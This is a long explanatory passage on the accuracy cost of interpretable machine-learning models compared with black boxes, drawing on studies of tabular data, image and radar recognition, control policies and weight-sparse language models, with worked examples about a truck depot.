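Rudin explains much of the disagreement by dividing prediction problems into two kinds. In a noisy problem, the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, as with loan defaults and re-arrests. In a non-noisy problem, the inputs determine the answer, as with whether a photograph shows a chair. She says very complex neural networks dominate work on images and language but "haven't made a dent on a multitude of noisy problems". On this view, the depot could predict next month's breakdowns with a small model, but might need a large one to recognise trucks in photographs.

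Breiman's results partly support her. His single tree was nearly as accurate as the forest on the diabetes data, where even the forest was often wrong, but it was much less accurate than the forest on the handwritten digits.

The distinction also explains why a small tree that can match a network's accuracy may still fail to imitate it. The depot's network always gives the same output for the same inputs, so its outputs contain no noise. A tree trained to copy them must reproduce a complicated function exactly, and Rudin and colleagues expect a real trade-off between simplicity and accuracy in such cases. A tree trained on actual breakdowns doesn't have to copy that function, so it could be right as often as the network while disagreeing with it about many trucks.

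Rudin and colleagues want interpretable models to be the default for many high-stakes decisions, particularly where outcomes are noisy and such models have performed well on similar problems. They allow exceptions for models that are 100% accurate, for tasks where nobody needs a reason, and for cases where building an interpretable model is impractical.

Buyers may find it hard to tell which kind of problem they have. Breiman describes noise as the effect of variables that nobody measured, so the amount of noise depends on the available data. If the depot installs brake sensors, a previously unpredictable fault may become almost perfectly predictable, and the existing model may no longer be good enough.

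A high error rate does not prove that a problem is noisy. On Breiman's data about types of glass, a random forest was wrong in 22.0% of cases and a single tree in 30.4%. Many of these errors may be due to the small dataset, which had only 214 samples in six classes. A buyer who put the errors down to chance and so chose the single tree would have lost about eight points of accuracy.

Language is harder for the theory to explain. Rudin counts it as non-noisy, which is reasonable for a task such as identifying the language a letter is written in. But large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, which is noisy by her definition because the same opening words can continue in many ways. The best models for this task are still enormous, probably because they learn from so much text that they can pick up complicated patterns despite the noise.

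There are also many good models for language. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that large neural networks can perform equally well while differing in their internal mechanisms. But nobody has found a class of small models that comes close to the good large ones at predicting text. Without such a class, noise and a large set of good models are not enough to make a small model accurate.

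## How much accuracy is lost on tables of records?

On tabular data (records in rows and columns, such as loan files or maintenance logs), readable models often come within about three percentage points of a black box's accuracy. On some datasets they match it, and on others the gap is much wider. Requiring a readable model can reduce accuracy, and requiring that it also be small can reduce it further. Many published comparisons measure only one of these losses.

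### The FICO challenge

The best-known example is a 2018 contest that the credit-scoring company FICO ran with Google and several universities. Entrants received the credit histories of about 10,000 people who had applied for credit against their homes, with 23 facts about each, and had to predict who would default. The rules asked for a black box and an explanation of it, but Rudin's team handed in a readable model instead. Rudin, in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, gives these results:

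| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Best black box on each measure | 73% (boosted trees) | 0.80 (neural network) |
| IBM's model, which won first prize | 71.8% | 0.62 |
| Rudin's team's model | 73.8% | 0.806 |

IBM's model consists of six questions. Rudin's is a larger, two-layer additive model that combines ten small scores into a final one, and a person can read each score separately. Rudin's model was as accurate as the best black box, and IBM's was two points less accurate.

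The 0.8-point lead of Rudin's model over the black box could be due to chance, so it does not show that readability improves accuracy. With 2,000 applicants held back for testing, chance alone would typically move a result of 73% up or down by about one point. Her team found that methods differed by less than a point on these data and attributed the differences to sampling.

The gap in AUC is much harder to dismiss, because IBM's model ranks applicants far less reliably than the neural network does. This is probably partly because its six questions give many applicants the same estimated risk, and AUC counts each tie as half a correct ranking. A lender that only approves or refuses loans might accept this, but one that charges riskier customers higher rates would have a poor basis for setting them.

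### From percentage points to errors and costs

In 10,000 cases, the black box (73% accurate) makes 2,700 errors and the six-question model (71.8% accurate) makes 2,820, or 120 more. How much this matters to the lender depends on how many of the errors are missed defaults and how many are wrongful refusals. Rudin does not separate the two, so the split in the next table is invented. The table assumes that half of the 10,000 applicants will default and that a missed default costs five times as much as refusing a good customer.

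| Model | Missed defaults | Good customers refused | Errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box, original cut-off | 1,350 | 1,350 | 2,700 | 8,100 |
| Six questions | 1,000 | 1,820 | 2,820 | 6,820 |
| Black box, stricter cut-off | 700 | 2,300 | 3,000 | 5,800 |

With its original cut-off, the black box makes fewer errors than the small model, but its errors cost the lender more in total because more of them are missed defaults. The lender can fix this by refusing applicants at a lower predicted risk. The black box then makes the most errors in the table, but their total cost is the lowest. A fair test therefore adjusts each model's cut-off to the buyer's costs before comparing the models. A small model may have less room to adjust, because six yes/no questions produce a limited number of risk levels.

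A gap that is small in percentage points can also mean a large relative increase in errors. In Heile and colleagues' tests of defer trees, a single small tree made 70 more errors per 10,000 than XGBoost on home-equity credit data, an increase of about 2%. On phishing websites, it made 200 more per 10,000 (470 against 270), an increase of 74%. An agency that filters its staff's web traffic would probably notice that second gap, though a lender might never notice the first.

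Summary figures can make such losses look small. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. If "predictive power" means improvement over guessing, and a complex model raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, then a simple model with 90% of that improvement reaches 86%. The simple model makes 1,400 errors per 10,000 predictions, compared with 1,000 for the complex one.

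### Additive models

Additive models have the best record among readable models. Billa and colleagues tested nine readable methods for predicting a number on 137 datasets, and seven for predicting one of two outcomes on 79 datasets. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model, came first in both groups. It narrowly beat symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, at predicting numbers. Its lead was also slight for two-way outcomes, where the other methods' F1 scores overlapped too much to rank them, except for naive Bayes, a method based on simple probabilities that did badly on most datasets.

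The team also tried to predict which method would do better from facts about the data, such as the number of records, the number of inputs and the balance between the two outcomes. This worked when the task was to predict a number but mostly failed when there were two possible outcomes. A depot that wants to sort trucks into defective and sound therefore has to try both a tree and an additive model, because it cannot tell from a description of its records which will do better.

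Billa and colleagues included no black box, so their results cannot show how much accuracy these methods lose compared with one. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) address that question for additive models in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. They compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data. "No strict trade-off" means only that a readable model need not be less accurate. The additive models could still lose a little accuracy on average, or a lot on a few datasets.

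In *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025) write that even the newer additive models often lag behind XGBoost and transformers, the type of neural network that language models use. Their NAMformer adds up one curve per input, as an additive model does, and then adds the output of a transformer that can combine the inputs in any way. They report that it matches the accuracy of black-box models while keeping the effect of each input visible.

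The transformer's share of the answer is still a black box. In the earlier example of an additive model, a truck's total of −1.0 gave a risk of 27%. If a transformer added 2.0 to that total, the risk would be 73%, and the inspector could not find out why even by reading every curve. A buyer who accepts such a model should at least ask how large the transformer's contribution typically is.

### Single trees and the price of a size limit

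For decision trees, the loss depends heavily on the permitted size and on how thoroughly a program searches for the best tree. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects on 109 datasets with two possible outcomes, comparing CART, the greedy method, with a program that finds the best tree within a size limit. With at most three, four and five questions per path, the optimal trees were more accurate by an average of 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 percentage points, or about 130 to 170 fewer errors per 10,000 cases.

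Without a size limit, CART was slightly more accurate on average than the optimal trees with five questions per path, but its trees were five times as large. So on a typical dataset from this collection, limiting a single tree to 32 leaves reduced accuracy very little, provided that a program searched for the best tree within that limit.

With enough data, greedy trees of unlimited size can become more accurate than small optimal trees. The researchers ran a separate test on three datasets of between 44,000 and 940,000 records, limiting the optimal trees to three questions per path, or eight leaves. On electricity data, an eight-leaf optimal tree built from 10,000 records was about as accurate as a greedy tree with more than a hundred leaves. The greedy trees kept improving as records were added, but some grew to tens of thousands of nodes.

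An eight-leaf tree soon reaches the limit of what it can express, however many records it learns from, which is another reason an agency with millions of files may benefit from a larger model. Noise, however, favours smaller models. When van der Linden and colleagues randomly reversed a large share of the outcomes in artificial data, unlimited greedy trees became less accurate than small optimal ones.

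The size limit also explains why earlier researchers disagreed about optimal trees. They usually found optimal trees more accurate than greedy ones when both had the same limit, but often found the opposite when the greedy trees could grow freely. In one comparison without a shared limit, the greedy trees could have up to 30 questions per path, while those from GOSDT, one of the two optimal methods tested, averaged no more than 3.4 leaves on any dataset. A supplier can easily make small trees look bad by comparing them with much larger ones.

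A buyer can also reduce accuracy by fixing a tree's exact size in advance. On small samples, optimal trees did worse than greedy trees of the same depth, but this disadvantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted the optimal trees' size by testing on held-back records. A specification should therefore set a maximum number of leaves and let the builder use fewer.

### Rare defects and the wrong target

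In tests by Billa and colleagues, ordinary greedy trees scored slightly higher than trees from GOSDT, the optimal method that penalizes each leaf. This seems to contradict van der Linden and colleagues' results, but GOSDT's trees were much smaller than the greedy trees, which could have up to six questions per path. Billa and colleagues also found GOSDT sensitive to imbalance between the two outcomes.

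A likely reason is that GOSDT normally minimises the share of errors, whereas Billa and colleagues judged the trees by F1. These measures can favour different trees, as the depot's hundred stripped vehicles show. The four-leaf tree makes 14 errors on them, so with a penalty of 0.01 per leaf it scores 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18. A one-leaf tree that releases every vehicle makes only ten errors and scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11. Lower scores are better, so if these were the training records, GOSDT would rank the one-leaf tree above the four-leaf tree, even though it inspects no vehicles and has an F1 of 0.

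The depot can avoid this by giving missed defects ten times the weight. Releasing every vehicle then causes 100 units of harm, compared with 32 for the four-leaf tree, so the tree is much better despite its extra leaves. Van der Linden and colleagues consider this freedom to choose the goal a major advantage of optimal search, which can use the real goal directly. A greedy method needs a stand-in, such as Gini impurity, and researchers have had trouble finding good ones for fairness or for errors that differ in seriousness.

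Trees have a different weakness when they predict a number, such as the cost of a repair. An ordinary leaf predicts the average of the training records that reached it, so a tree cannot predict $8,000 if no past repair cost more than $5,000. If an army moves its trucks from a temperate base to a desert, and repairs there cost more than any in its records, the tree will underestimate them. Billa and colleagues trained the methods without a quarter of the range of outcomes, then tested them on that quarter. Decision trees fell in the ranking, while the explainable boosting machine and symbolic regression stayed near the top.

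### Trees against boosted trees

Comparing trees with other trees does not show how much less accurate they are than a black box. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) provides figures for seven public datasets. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible outcome, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one.

| Task | Records | Logistic regression | Single tree | XGBoost |
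|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income level | 48,842 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Customers who leave | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Credit risk | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Spam email | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| Type of forest cover | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Phase of a gesture | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |

The tree scores only 0.015 below XGBoost on predicting which customers leave and 0.028 below on income, but 0.098 below on forest cover and 0.190 below on gestures. Logistic regression comes within 0.015 of XGBoost on credit risk, where the tree does poorly, but fails badly on car ratings, where the tree does fairly well. A buyer who tried only one of these two readable models would overestimate the accuracy lost on either credit risk or car ratings.

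These results partly fit Rudin's distinction between noisy and non-noisy problems. Whether a customer leaves depends on many things that no record contains, while measurements of a moving body may come close to determining the phase of a gesture. The forest data also have by far the most records, so their wide gap is consistent with the Delft team's finding that large trees keep improving with more data. Seven datasets are too few, though, to separate the effect of noise from that of dataset size or the number of possible outcomes. Rudin's summary that most methods are equally accurate on tabular data, "including sparse models", describes the credit results fairly well but the gesture results poorly.

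The trees in this table may be large. Elhadri and colleagues had a program choose whether to limit each path to 5, 10, 15 or 20 questions. The lowest limit allows 32 leaves, and the highest allows more than a million, which is more than the number of records in any of the datasets. The paper doesn't give the trees' final sizes. The accuracy gaps therefore mainly show how much a buyer loses by using one tree instead of a large collection of them, and a limit of eight leaves could add to the loss.

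The clearest evidence on small trees comes from Heile and colleagues, who compared them with XGBoost. On the five datasets described earlier, the small tree was 0.7 to 6.7 points less accurate than XGBoost, and the gap was about three points or less on four of them.

Elhadri and colleagues mainly wanted to present their own model that avoids the loss. On gestures it scored 0.634, almost the same as XGBoost. It splits a neural network's internal signals into separate features, adds them up with fixed weights, and describes each feature with a short rule. For example, one rule in the income model covers people who are unmarried, aged 37 or under and below a certain level of education.

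An auditor might not agree with Elhadri and colleagues that this model is fully interpretable. An average decision involves 32 active features on the gesture data and 115 on the forest data. A separate program works out the rules afterwards, so they are a post-hoc explanation of a neural network. The rules are also incomplete, as the researchers acknowledge. The program cannot find a rule for every feature, and the rule about unmarried people covers only 61% of the training records that strongly activate its feature.

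### Predicting re-arrest

Criminal justice provides some of the most direct evidence from government records. The three-rule model that Rudin often cites predicts that a person will be re-arrested within two years if any of these conditions holds:

- The person has more than three prior crimes.
- The person is male and 18 to 20 years old.
- The person is 21 to 23 years old and has two or three prior crimes.

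The model predicts re-arrest for a 22-year-old woman with two prior crimes, who meets the last condition, but not for a 30-year-old man with three, who meets none. Rudin's group found that these rules match the accuracy of COMPAS and many modern machine-learning methods on the Florida records. On other datasets and other kinds of re-arrest, small linear models and small sets of rules performed about as well as black boxes.

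The readable models' match with modern machine-learning methods is stronger evidence than their match with COMPAS, because those methods could use any pattern in the records, while experts designed COMPAS without machine learning. Much of this research comes from advocates of readable models, but the datasets are widely available and other researchers have had years to find a black box that does clearly better.

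A small model can match a large one here partly because neither predicts very well. The falling trees described earlier were wrong in about 30% of cases on the US justice department's recidivism data. A court that replaced a black box with three rules might lose no accuracy and still misjudge thousands of people. The data also records arrests rather than crimes, so an accurate model may partly be predicting where the police patrol.

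### Tabular foundation models

Most of these comparisons use XGBoost or an ordinary neural network as the black box, and newer black boxes, such as tabular foundation models, may be more accurate. These are large neural networks that a developer trains once on many datasets and buyers then apply to their own records. The first prominent one, TabPFN, was trained on millions of artificial datasets. A depot would give it the records of past trucks, their known outcomes and the new truck's record together, and it would return a prediction without further training.

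*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes how quickly these models have developed. The original TabPFN of 2022 could handle up to 1,000 records and took less than a second. Two successors in 2025 raised the limit to 10,000 and then 50,000, and a rival, TabICL, accepts up to 500,000. Version 2.5, the newest TabPFN it covers, matches complicated combinations of models automatically tuned for four hours.

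Foundation models could widen the accuracy gap, especially for small agencies. With only a few thousand records, a complicated model trained from scratch can easily mistake chance patterns for real ones, so a simple model is often nearly as accurate. A foundation model reduces that problem by starting with what it learned from other datasets. It still cannot predict outcomes that depend on chance, so its advantage on loan defaults or re-arrests should be limited. It is unclear how much the gap has grown, because matching the accuracy of heavily tuned black boxes does not show how far an eight-leaf tree would fall behind.

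To make foundation models less opaque, Miftachov and colleagues change the last step of TabICL so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes. Suppose the model assesses truck 17 by giving three past trucks weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first was defective. The predicted risk of a defect is then 50%, and an inspector can compare the files on all three trucks with truck 17. On 55 datasets, the modified model performed about as well as existing foundation models.

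This works only if the weight falls on few cases. The researchers measure the concentration by perplexity, which is about 2.8 in the example, meaning that the prediction is spread as if over 2.8 equally weighted trucks. If it were 3,000, there would be too many files to check. Even with three trucks, the network decides which past cases count as similar, so the inspector can see that the first truck received half of the weight but not the reason for it.

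A foundation model can also build a readable model that is then used without it. GAMformer, another system that Miftachov and colleagues describe, estimates the curves of an additive model in a single pass. A depot could print those curves and make its decisions from them. This seems more promising for an auditor than a black box with a transparent last step, though the curves would still have the usual limits of an additive model.

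### Measuring the loss on a buyer's own records

The datasets named in these comparisons cover subjects such as credit, income, spam, forests and re-arrest. None covers military truck repairs, suspected procurement fraud or personnel records, so the depot cannot look up how much accuracy it would lose. For repair work, it may also need to predict when a part will fail rather than whether it will. Zhang (2026), in the Duke dissertation *Sparse and Accurate Models Towards Interpretable Machine Learning*, develops optimal small trees for such problems and reports that sparse models can match or exceed black boxes on them. A buyer cannot tell from this claim, or from the phrase "no strict trade-off", how often sparse models perform that well.

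The depot can measure how much accuracy it loses to readability and how much to the size limit by testing three models on the same held-back trucks: the best black box it can find, the best readable model of any size, and the best readable model within the limit. Suppose they are right 93%, 92.5% and 90% of the time. Requiring a readable model then adds 50 errors per 10,000 predictions, and the size limit adds another 250. The depot would do better to allow a few more leaves, or an additive model, than to buy the black box. If the figures were 93%, 90.5% and 90%, a larger readable model would hardly help, and the depot would have to decide whether 300 extra errors are acceptable or whether a hybrid could avoid some of them.

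The test needs enough trucks to detect the difference. Suppose two models differ in accuracy by 1.2 points, as the black box and IBM's model did, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the trucks. With 100 stripped trucks, chance typically shifts the measured gap by about 3.2 points, so the worse model could easily come out ahead. The depot would need about 2,800 trucks before a gap of 1.2 points was twice the typical effect of chance. Few depots can take that many trucks apart, so most would have to wait for repair records to accumulate. Even then, trucks that the old model released may never be properly inspected.

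## How much accuracy is lost on images, radar and text?

On raw images and text, a small decision tree is usually much less accurate than a neural network, so engineers rarely use one alone. Instead, they have a network turn the pixels or words into more useful features, which are then processed in readable steps. Some of these hybrids are as accurate as ordinary networks in laboratory tests, but nobody can read how the network found the features.

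### Why a short tree fails on pixels and words

A pixel has no fixed meaning, unlike a column in the depot's records, which means the same thing for every truck. The same pixel might show a wheel in one photograph and the sky in the next because the truck has moved slightly. Mumuni and Mumuni note that single pixels give no relevant clue to a model's decision, and that their values can change without affecting how the picture looks to a person.

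Suppose an infrared image has 100 by 100 pixels, and a running engine shows up as one bright pixel that could be anywhere. A decision tree that tests single pixels can rule out an engine only after checking all 10,000, so it needs 10,001 leaves. If the tree is given the brightness of the brightest pixel as an input, it needs only one decision point. That feature is easy to compute, but nobody knows how to write a formula for "looks like a truck" that works from every angle and in any light, so a network has to learn to recognise trucks from examples.

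Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, trace the problem to the way an ordinary tree tests only one input at each decision point. This works well for tables, where the order of the columns carries no information, but the meaning of a pixel or word depends on its neighbours. This helps explain why Breiman's single tree did much worse than his random forest on handwritten digits, even though the images were small and simple.

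Text has the same problem. The repair notes "replaced the pump, not the filter" and "replaced the filter, not the pump" contain the same words, so a tree that only tests which words are present gives both the same result. This hardly matters for some tasks. A single tree did fairly well on the spam data described earlier because those records already counted particular words, and certain words are good evidence of spam.

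Each decision point could instead use a complicated function of many inputs, with a penalty for complexity. Seet and colleagues conclude that such a tree would be extremely inefficient to train because there are so many possible functions. The methods below therefore use a neural network to find the features.

### Comparing parts of an image with stored examples

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with examples from its training. It works in three steps:

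1. A neural network divides the image into a grid and describes each cell with a list of numbers.
2. The program compares every cell with a set of stored prototypes, such as a patch from a training photograph that shows a tank's wheels. It keeps the best match for each prototype.
3. It adds up the matches, usually with weights, to get a score for each category, and the highest score wins.

An analyst can then see which part of the new image matched which stored patch, and how much each match contributed.

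MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, partly sponsored *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017), an early version that compared whole images. The paper claims only that a person can "partially trace" the path to a classification. ProtoPNet (2019) was the first to compare parts of images, and most later versions are based on it.

Published accuracy figures for these networks vary widely, even on the same photographs of 200 bird species. ProtoPNet identified 70.2% of the birds correctly in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) and 79.2% in *Personalized Interpretability* (2025). Its successor ProtoPool scored 67.3% and 85.5% respectively, which reverses their ranking. Differences in training probably explain much of the variation. A buyer therefore can't take the accuracy loss from a published table and has to train both kinds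 of network on the same images.

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) made that kind of comparison. Earlier prototype networks were hard to train because the prototypes had to be adjusted to a network that was also changing, and several prototypes could represent the same thing. OPAL fixes the prototypes' positions in advance by giving each category the same number of slots, for example three. At each location in the image, all the slots share a total strength of 1. OPAL then takes each slot's highest strength across the image.

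To make the final decision, the model adds up the scores in each category's slots and chooses the category with the largest total. The paper describes this step using distances between vectors, but the formula reduces to addition. If the three slots for "truck" score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 and those for "tank" score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and 0.6, so the answer is "truck". This is close to a scoring sheet, except that a network computes the scores.

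Carretero and colleagues report that OPAL consistently outperformed the same networks without prototypes on five datasets of birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers. If other teams confirm this, prototypes need not reduce accuracy on such photographs. But the same network without prototypes is easier to match than the best image model a buyer could find. Most work on prototypes has also used these narrow datasets, although *ProtoQuant* (2026) extends the approach to ImageNet, a general dataset with 1,000 categories.

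Several things about a prototype network remain unreadable:

- **What a match means.** The analyst sees two patches and a similarity score, but the network does not state whether they match in shape, colour or shadow. She has to guess.
- **Whether a prototype stands for one thing.** *Personalized Interpretability* shows a prototype that confused a bird's head with its wing. It also reports purity, which measures how consistently a prototype picks out the same part. ProtoTree, a decision tree whose decision points each look for a prototype, was 82.2% accurate but had an average purity of only 0.13 out of 1. An auditor could follow every path in that tree without knowing what most of the tests were looking for.
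- **Where the evidence came from.** A cell in the last layer of a deep network can draw on pixels from much of the image, so the highlighted patch may not contain everything that affected the match. *ProtoQuant* includes a test for this kind of misalignment.

The number of prototypes is also a problem. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, ProtoPNet used about 1,350 of its 2,000 prototypes in a typical decision. PIP-Net, a later design, was more accurate (74.0%) and used about 68 per decision, which is still a lot to review for an analyst who has to check hundreds of images a day.

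### Deciding from named concepts

Pang Wei Koh and others introduced the concept bottleneck network in 2020. Its features are named in advance, so nobody has to guess what they mean. People label each training image with concepts such as "tracks", "turret" and "cargo bed". A network learns to predict these concepts from the pixels, and a second model makes the final prediction from the concepts alone.

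That second model can be a small tree. If the vehicle has no tracks, it is a truck. If it has tracks and a turret, it is a tank. If it has tracks but no turret, it is a tractor. An analyst who sees a turret that the network missed can correct that one entry, and the tree immediately gives a new answer. An analyst can't correct a prototype network as simply.

The design can lose accuracy because mistakes about concepts add up. If the network gets each concept right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both the tracks and the turret right for about 90% of tanks. An ordinary network does not have to recognise either part and can use any other clue that helps.

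The list of concepts may also leave out something important. Four yes/no concepts have 16 combinations, so the second model can give at most 16 answers. Distinguishing 200 bird species takes at least eight such concepts, and in practice many more. Mumuni and Mumuni warn that techniques of this kind can impose constraints that reduce accuracy. How much accuracy is lost depends largely on how well the concepts cover the task, so a figure measured on birds would be of little use to an army estimating the loss on tanks.

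Designers can recover some accuracy by passing on probabilities instead of yes/no answers, but this can make the model harder to interpret. Suppose turrets are more common in desert photographs. During training, the network may learn to output a turret probability of 0.62 in the desert and 0.58 elsewhere, and the second model may learn to use that difference. The column is still labelled "turret", but it now also contains information about the landscape. A buyer can prevent this by requiring yes/no concepts and accepting lower accuracy.

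Even then, the analyst cannot see how the network decided that there was a turret. She can look for the turret in the photograph herself, which is an advantage over getting only a label. This check helps much less when the image is hard for a person to interpret, as radar images often are.

### Recognising vehicles, ships and aircraft in radar images

Synthetic aperture radar sends out pulses from different angles and calculates an image from the echoes. It works in any weather, which makes it useful to armies. The MSTAR radar images, from DARPA and the US Air Force's research laboratory, show military vehicles. Researchers have used them as a key benchmark for three decades, according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026).

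Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR*, developed an interpretable program that identifies targets in radar images. Physicists can approximate a vehicle's radar echo as the sum of echoes from simple shapes, such as a cylinder, a sphere or two plates that meet at an angle. The program estimates these shapes for each training image and groups them into components, usually six. It trains a deep network to split the network's internal features into parts that match the components. A single final layer then weights the parts to identify the target.

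The table shows the accuracy that Wang and colleagues report with few and with many training images of each type.

| Dataset | Task | 10 images per type | Most images per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 10 ground vehicles | 92.3% | 99.96% (220 images) |
| OpenSARShip | 6 ship types | 69.1% | 85.1% (200 images) |
| FUSAR-Ship | 5 ship classes | 61.0% | 78.2% (100 images) |
| SAR-AIRcraft | 6 airliner types | 63.5% | 90.7% (150 images) |

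On MSTAR, Wang and colleagues' method matched the best of the competing methods they list, and with 20 images per type it was slightly ahead of them. These results suggest that a readable final step need not reduce accuracy much. However, the tables don't include the same network without that step, so they don't isolate the loss. On OpenSARShip, the method beat its closest competitor by 28 percentage points, but other differences in the set-up may have contributed to such a large lead.

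All of this is laboratory evidence. In the MSTAR test, the vehicle sits in the middle of the image. The training and test images show the same single vehicle of each type, and the radar's viewing angle changes only from 17 to 15 degrees between the two sets. A score of 99.96% shows that the program can recognise the same ten vehicles from almost the same angle, but not how it would cope with a different T-72 tank under camouflage netting. The aircraft are civilian airliners, mostly at large Chinese airports.

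The overall accuracy of 85% on ships also hides a serious failure on some types. With 200 training images per type, the program recognised over 99% of container ships but only 31% of fishing boats and none of the 165 general cargo ships. The overall figure would badly mislead a navy looking for smugglers in fishing boats. Counting the errors for each type reveals the problem, which inspecting the program's readable weights would not have done.

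The recogniser is also harder to read than a sum of six parts would be. Wang and colleagues show a chart with one weight per component, but the chart summarises a grid of numbers that the final layer receives for each component and each of the network's internal channels. Some versions also group the shapes by statistical similarity instead of geometry, so a component may not correspond to a simple shape such as a cylinder. The network that extracts the features is still a black box.

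Estimating the shapes is slow, and Wang and colleagues say that running the method in real time remains a challenge. They suggest that other meaningful components could replace the radar shapes. That might allow a version for sonar or ordinary satellite photographs, but all four of their datasets are radar, so they did not measure how accurate such a version would be.

### Trees that imitate a control policy

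Software that flies a drone chooses an action many times a second, using a rule called a policy. Engineers often train a neural network to learn a policy by trial and error in a simulator. They can then train a small decision tree to imitate the network and let the tree fly the drone. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, the tree makes the decisions itself, so the path through its branches shows exactly how it chose each action.

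A tree fitted to records of what the network does in many situations can fail because small errors build up. If the tree disagrees with the network on 1% of decisions and makes ten decisions a second, the chance of at least one disagreement within ten seconds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A single wrong action may put the drone in a position the network never reached, so the records don't cover it and the tree is more likely to make another mistake.

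VIPER, a method that Osbert Bastani and others published in 2018, deals with this by letting the tree fly in the simulator. The program computes what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached, adds those actions to the records, and builds a new tree, repeating the process several times. It also gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action would do more harm, so that a tree of limited size is accurate in those situations.

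Small trees are better suited to control than to photographs, because inputs such as height, speed and tilt already have a meaning. But they have difficulty with a policy that compares two readings, just as they do with comparing the depot's left and right brake pads. Suppose the network steers left whenever the drone's drift exceeds its tilt, with both measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and all combinations equally common. A tree that tests one reading at a time can have 50 leaves and still disagree with the network in 1% of situations. If "drift minus tilt" is added as an input, the tree needs only two leaves.

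It is also easier to prove how a tree will behave. Bastani and colleagues produced one tree that never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong and another that keeps a simulated pole balanced on a cart, and proved both results. An army would value such a guarantee for a drone, but these proofs apply to the equations of the simulation and fail if a real drone meets gusts of wind or sensor faults that the equations leave out. If the drone steers by camera, the tree also needs a neural network to interpret the images, and the proof would have to cover that network's mistakes too.

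### Language models with most weights set to zero

No known class of small models predicts text as well as the large ones, so OpenAI researchers have tried to make the networks themselves sparser (*Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, 2025).

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. At that rate, the depot's million-weight network would have about a thousand nonzero weights.

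The team then looked for circuits, the small parts of a model that perform particular tasks. It used 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, the program removed as much of the model as it could while keeping the error below a fixed level. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, which is good evidence that the model relies on that circuit to perform it.

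One circuit uses nine connections to close quotation marks in Python code, where the closing mark must match the opening one, single or double. One internal unit responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later part of the network uses the first unit to find the opening quote and copies the second unit's value forward, so the model can close the text with the matching mark.

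Reading a circuit can also reveal a fault that ordinary tests missed. Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute this signal, because the same brackets would be averaged over more text. When they tested long lists, the model made the predicted mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A buyer could hope to find faults in a readable vehicle recogniser in the same way.

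The loss here is easiest to measure in computing power. Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of comparable capability. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. A more modest aim is to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

The circuits also cover very little of what even these small models do. The researchers chose tasks that looked simple and explained three of the circuits by hand, which took about a day each. The list circuit has hundreds of connections to the rest of the model, so it would be hard to trace without knowing the task beforehand. How to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights is still unsolved.

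The team also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one to help study the dense model, with "bridges" that translate between their internal signals. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quote made the dense model more likely to produce the other type. This could eventually help auditors examine a model that is too expensive to rebuild in sparse form, but the researchers describe the results as preliminary.

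Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many of the remaining weights a person could understand one at a time. Their program sets a weight to zero, finds the places in a text where this changes the model's predictions, and has another language model write a short rule describing them. One weight affected predictions mainly near words such as "called" and "shouted".

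The program then tests the rule on new text. Suppose that removing the weight increases the model's error by 100 units. The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies removes at least 75 of those units, and restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply removes at most 25. The rule may not apply to more than half of the text, because otherwise a rule that applied everywhere would always pass.

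In the sparse model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the non-zero weights that the program sampled had a rule that held up reliably on new text. For two models of the same design trained on simple stories, it was 9.6% for the sparse one and 1.5% for the dense one. For Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, it was 0.4%. Sparsity clearly helps, but most non-zero weights in even the best model still have no reliable short description. Even a good rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

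### Why written reasoning is not a decision path

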